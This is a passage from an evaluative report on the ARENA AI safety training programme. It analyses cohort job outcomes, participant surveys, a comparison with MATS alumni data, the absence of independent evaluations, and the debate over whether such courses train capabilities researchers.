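| 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 24 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6, all held before the course | 6 | 13 |

Across the five runs, 22 of 143 people had a confirmed role when they finished. Of those 22, all six in the eighth run and at least five of the eight in the fifth had their roles before they arrived, so at most 11 people, or 8% of the total, could have found one during the course. The true number may be lower, because ARENA's count for the sixth run included offers to continue existing work.

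The number of confirmed roles probably depends more on whom ARENA admits than on how well it teaches. The fifth and eighth cohorts had the most confirmed roles and also the most people already in AI safety. The seventh had few such people and no confirmed roles, yet its members reported some of the largest gains in skill. In the fifth cohort, the roles were mainly research scientist or doctoral positions, and people who already had one often came to ARENA to prepare for it.

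At least six of 82 people across the sixth, seventh and eighth runs credited ARENA or LISA with leading to a job or a hiring process. In the sixth run, one person found a part-time safety role through ARENA and at least two others began hiring processes because of it. One person in the seventh run and two in the eighth said that being at ARENA or LISA had led to a hiring process. ARENA described the two in the eighth run as "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs they would not otherwise have got, but neither had reported an offer yet.

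Five weeks is too short to judge a course's effect on careers, because many people apply for jobs only after they finish and hiring can take months. The counts may therefore miss most of ARENA's effect and include jobs it had nothing to do with. They also don't separate software engineers from academics or people already in the field, so they can't show which group benefited most.

Participants became more confident that AI safety was right for them. Their average confidence rose by about half a point in the fourth, fifth and seventh runs, by 0.7 in the sixth and by 1.3 in the eighth, which had started lowest. Eighteen of the 26 people in the eighth run said their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant. Interest in AI safety does not always lead to technical work. In the second run, one of the most common changes was greater interest in AI governance,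 which surprised the organisers.

### Longer follow-ups and outside evaluations

O'Rourke and McDougall planned to ask the second cohort after about six months what they were doing and whether the skills and contacts they gained from ARENA had helped. No follow-up results appear to be public for that cohort or any later one.

In the call for its seventh run, ARENA said that alumni had joined the MATS, LASR and Pivotal fellowships, taken engineering jobs at Apollo Research, METR (which tests what AI models can do) and UK AISI, and founded new safety organisations. It did not say how many of the roughly 120 people who had attended by then had taken each path, or how many had taken any of them.

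ARENA's own reports document the public careers of only a few alumni. Liza Tennant took part in the fifth run while at University College London, and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the sixth run that September. Tennant has since returned to speak in the RL week. The former TA who criticised ARENA went on to work at MATS. These examples show that graduates can get jobs at these organisations, but ARENA is more likely to invite back people who have done well.

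MATS has published a follow-up survey of its alumni, but ARENA has published nothing comparable. The 2024 survey covered alumni of MATS's first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

About 56 of roughly 157 MATS alumni said they were doing alignment work, but the low response rate makes the overall result much less certain. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work and 90% if all of them were. MATS also selects people for mentored research, so its graduates may be more committed to the field than ARENA's. The survey still included useful questions about what the programme had changed. For example, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by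 more than six months.

There appears to be no outside evaluation of MLAB or ARENA. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, another training programme, commissioned one from the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp with friends in the community, and that the organisers could comment before publication. A completely independent evaluator may be hard to find in a field this small, but someone outside ARENA could at least collect participants' answers and keep them anonymous.

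### Whether the courses train capabilities researchers

In 2023, a reader suggested that ARENA was training capabilities researchers, a concern that good outcomes on technical skills do not address. Replying under O'Rourke and McDougall's report, McDougall pointed to more than how participants were selected. Participants had shared an office and discussion groups with alignment researchers, and all of them had chosen a capstone related to alignment, though this was not strictly compulsory. Nearly half were still working on those projects. In the exit survey, the median participant put their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety at over 70%.

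Another reader thought such intentions might not last. Safety work is less stable than capabilities work, often pays less and has fewer openings. People could train for it, fail to find a job and then take a capabilities job that uses the same skills. Their jobs in the first year after the course would be a poor guide to their jobs two or three years later.

A participant in the second run then described almost exactly this situation. They wanted to work in alignment and were applying to several labs, but had spent several months with partial funding or none. They said that if this continued, there was "a good chance" they would work in capabilities the next year, since they preferred that to financial trading or other jobs outside machine learning. They did not blame ARENA. They thought any course that produced competent researchers would give some people the skills for capabilities work,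 and that McDougall had taken reasonable steps to limit this.

McDougall was prepared to reconsider if check-ins with ARENA or MLAB participants more than a year later found "a nontrivial fraction" working in capabilities, but did not think this at all likely. McDougall already assumed that at least a few MLAB graduates worked in capabilities, and expected the benefit from the others to outweigh this.

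Whether a course does more good than harm depends on more than how many people take each kind of job. Suppose it leads ten people into safety work and one into capabilities work, and none of them would have done that work otherwise. The course does more good than harm if the one person does less than ten times as much harm as the good each of the others does. People who disagree about how dangerous capabilities work is can therefore reach different conclusions from the same figures. Someone who would have joined a capabilities team anyway adds to the harm only if the course made them better at the job.

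No published follow-up has tested the prediction, although everyone it concerned finished their courses more than three years ago. The evidence since then is indirect. In the eighth run, 25 of 26 participants planned to pursue a role in AI safety, and the other was interested in its overlap with biosecurity. The MATS survey suggests that many people who train for safety research stay in it. Both results support McDougall, but the first relies on participants' plans on the last day, which is the kind of evidence the second reader distrusted.

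Alumni now work at Apollo Research and UK AISI, which were new or did not yet exist when the unfunded participant wrote, so graduates have more places to work. But after its seventh run, ARENA still described the market for technical safety jobs as highly competitive. A graduate who cannot afford to wait for a safety job may face the same choice as in 2023.

An employer's name doesn't show whether a participant went on to safety work, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build more powerful models and also do safety research. The OpenAI hire from ARENA 2.0 joined an evals team, which is usually considered safety work. For others, such as Tennant, ARENA names the company but not the team. To be useful, a check-in would have to cover what participants work on and whether they would have chosen it if they had found a safety job.
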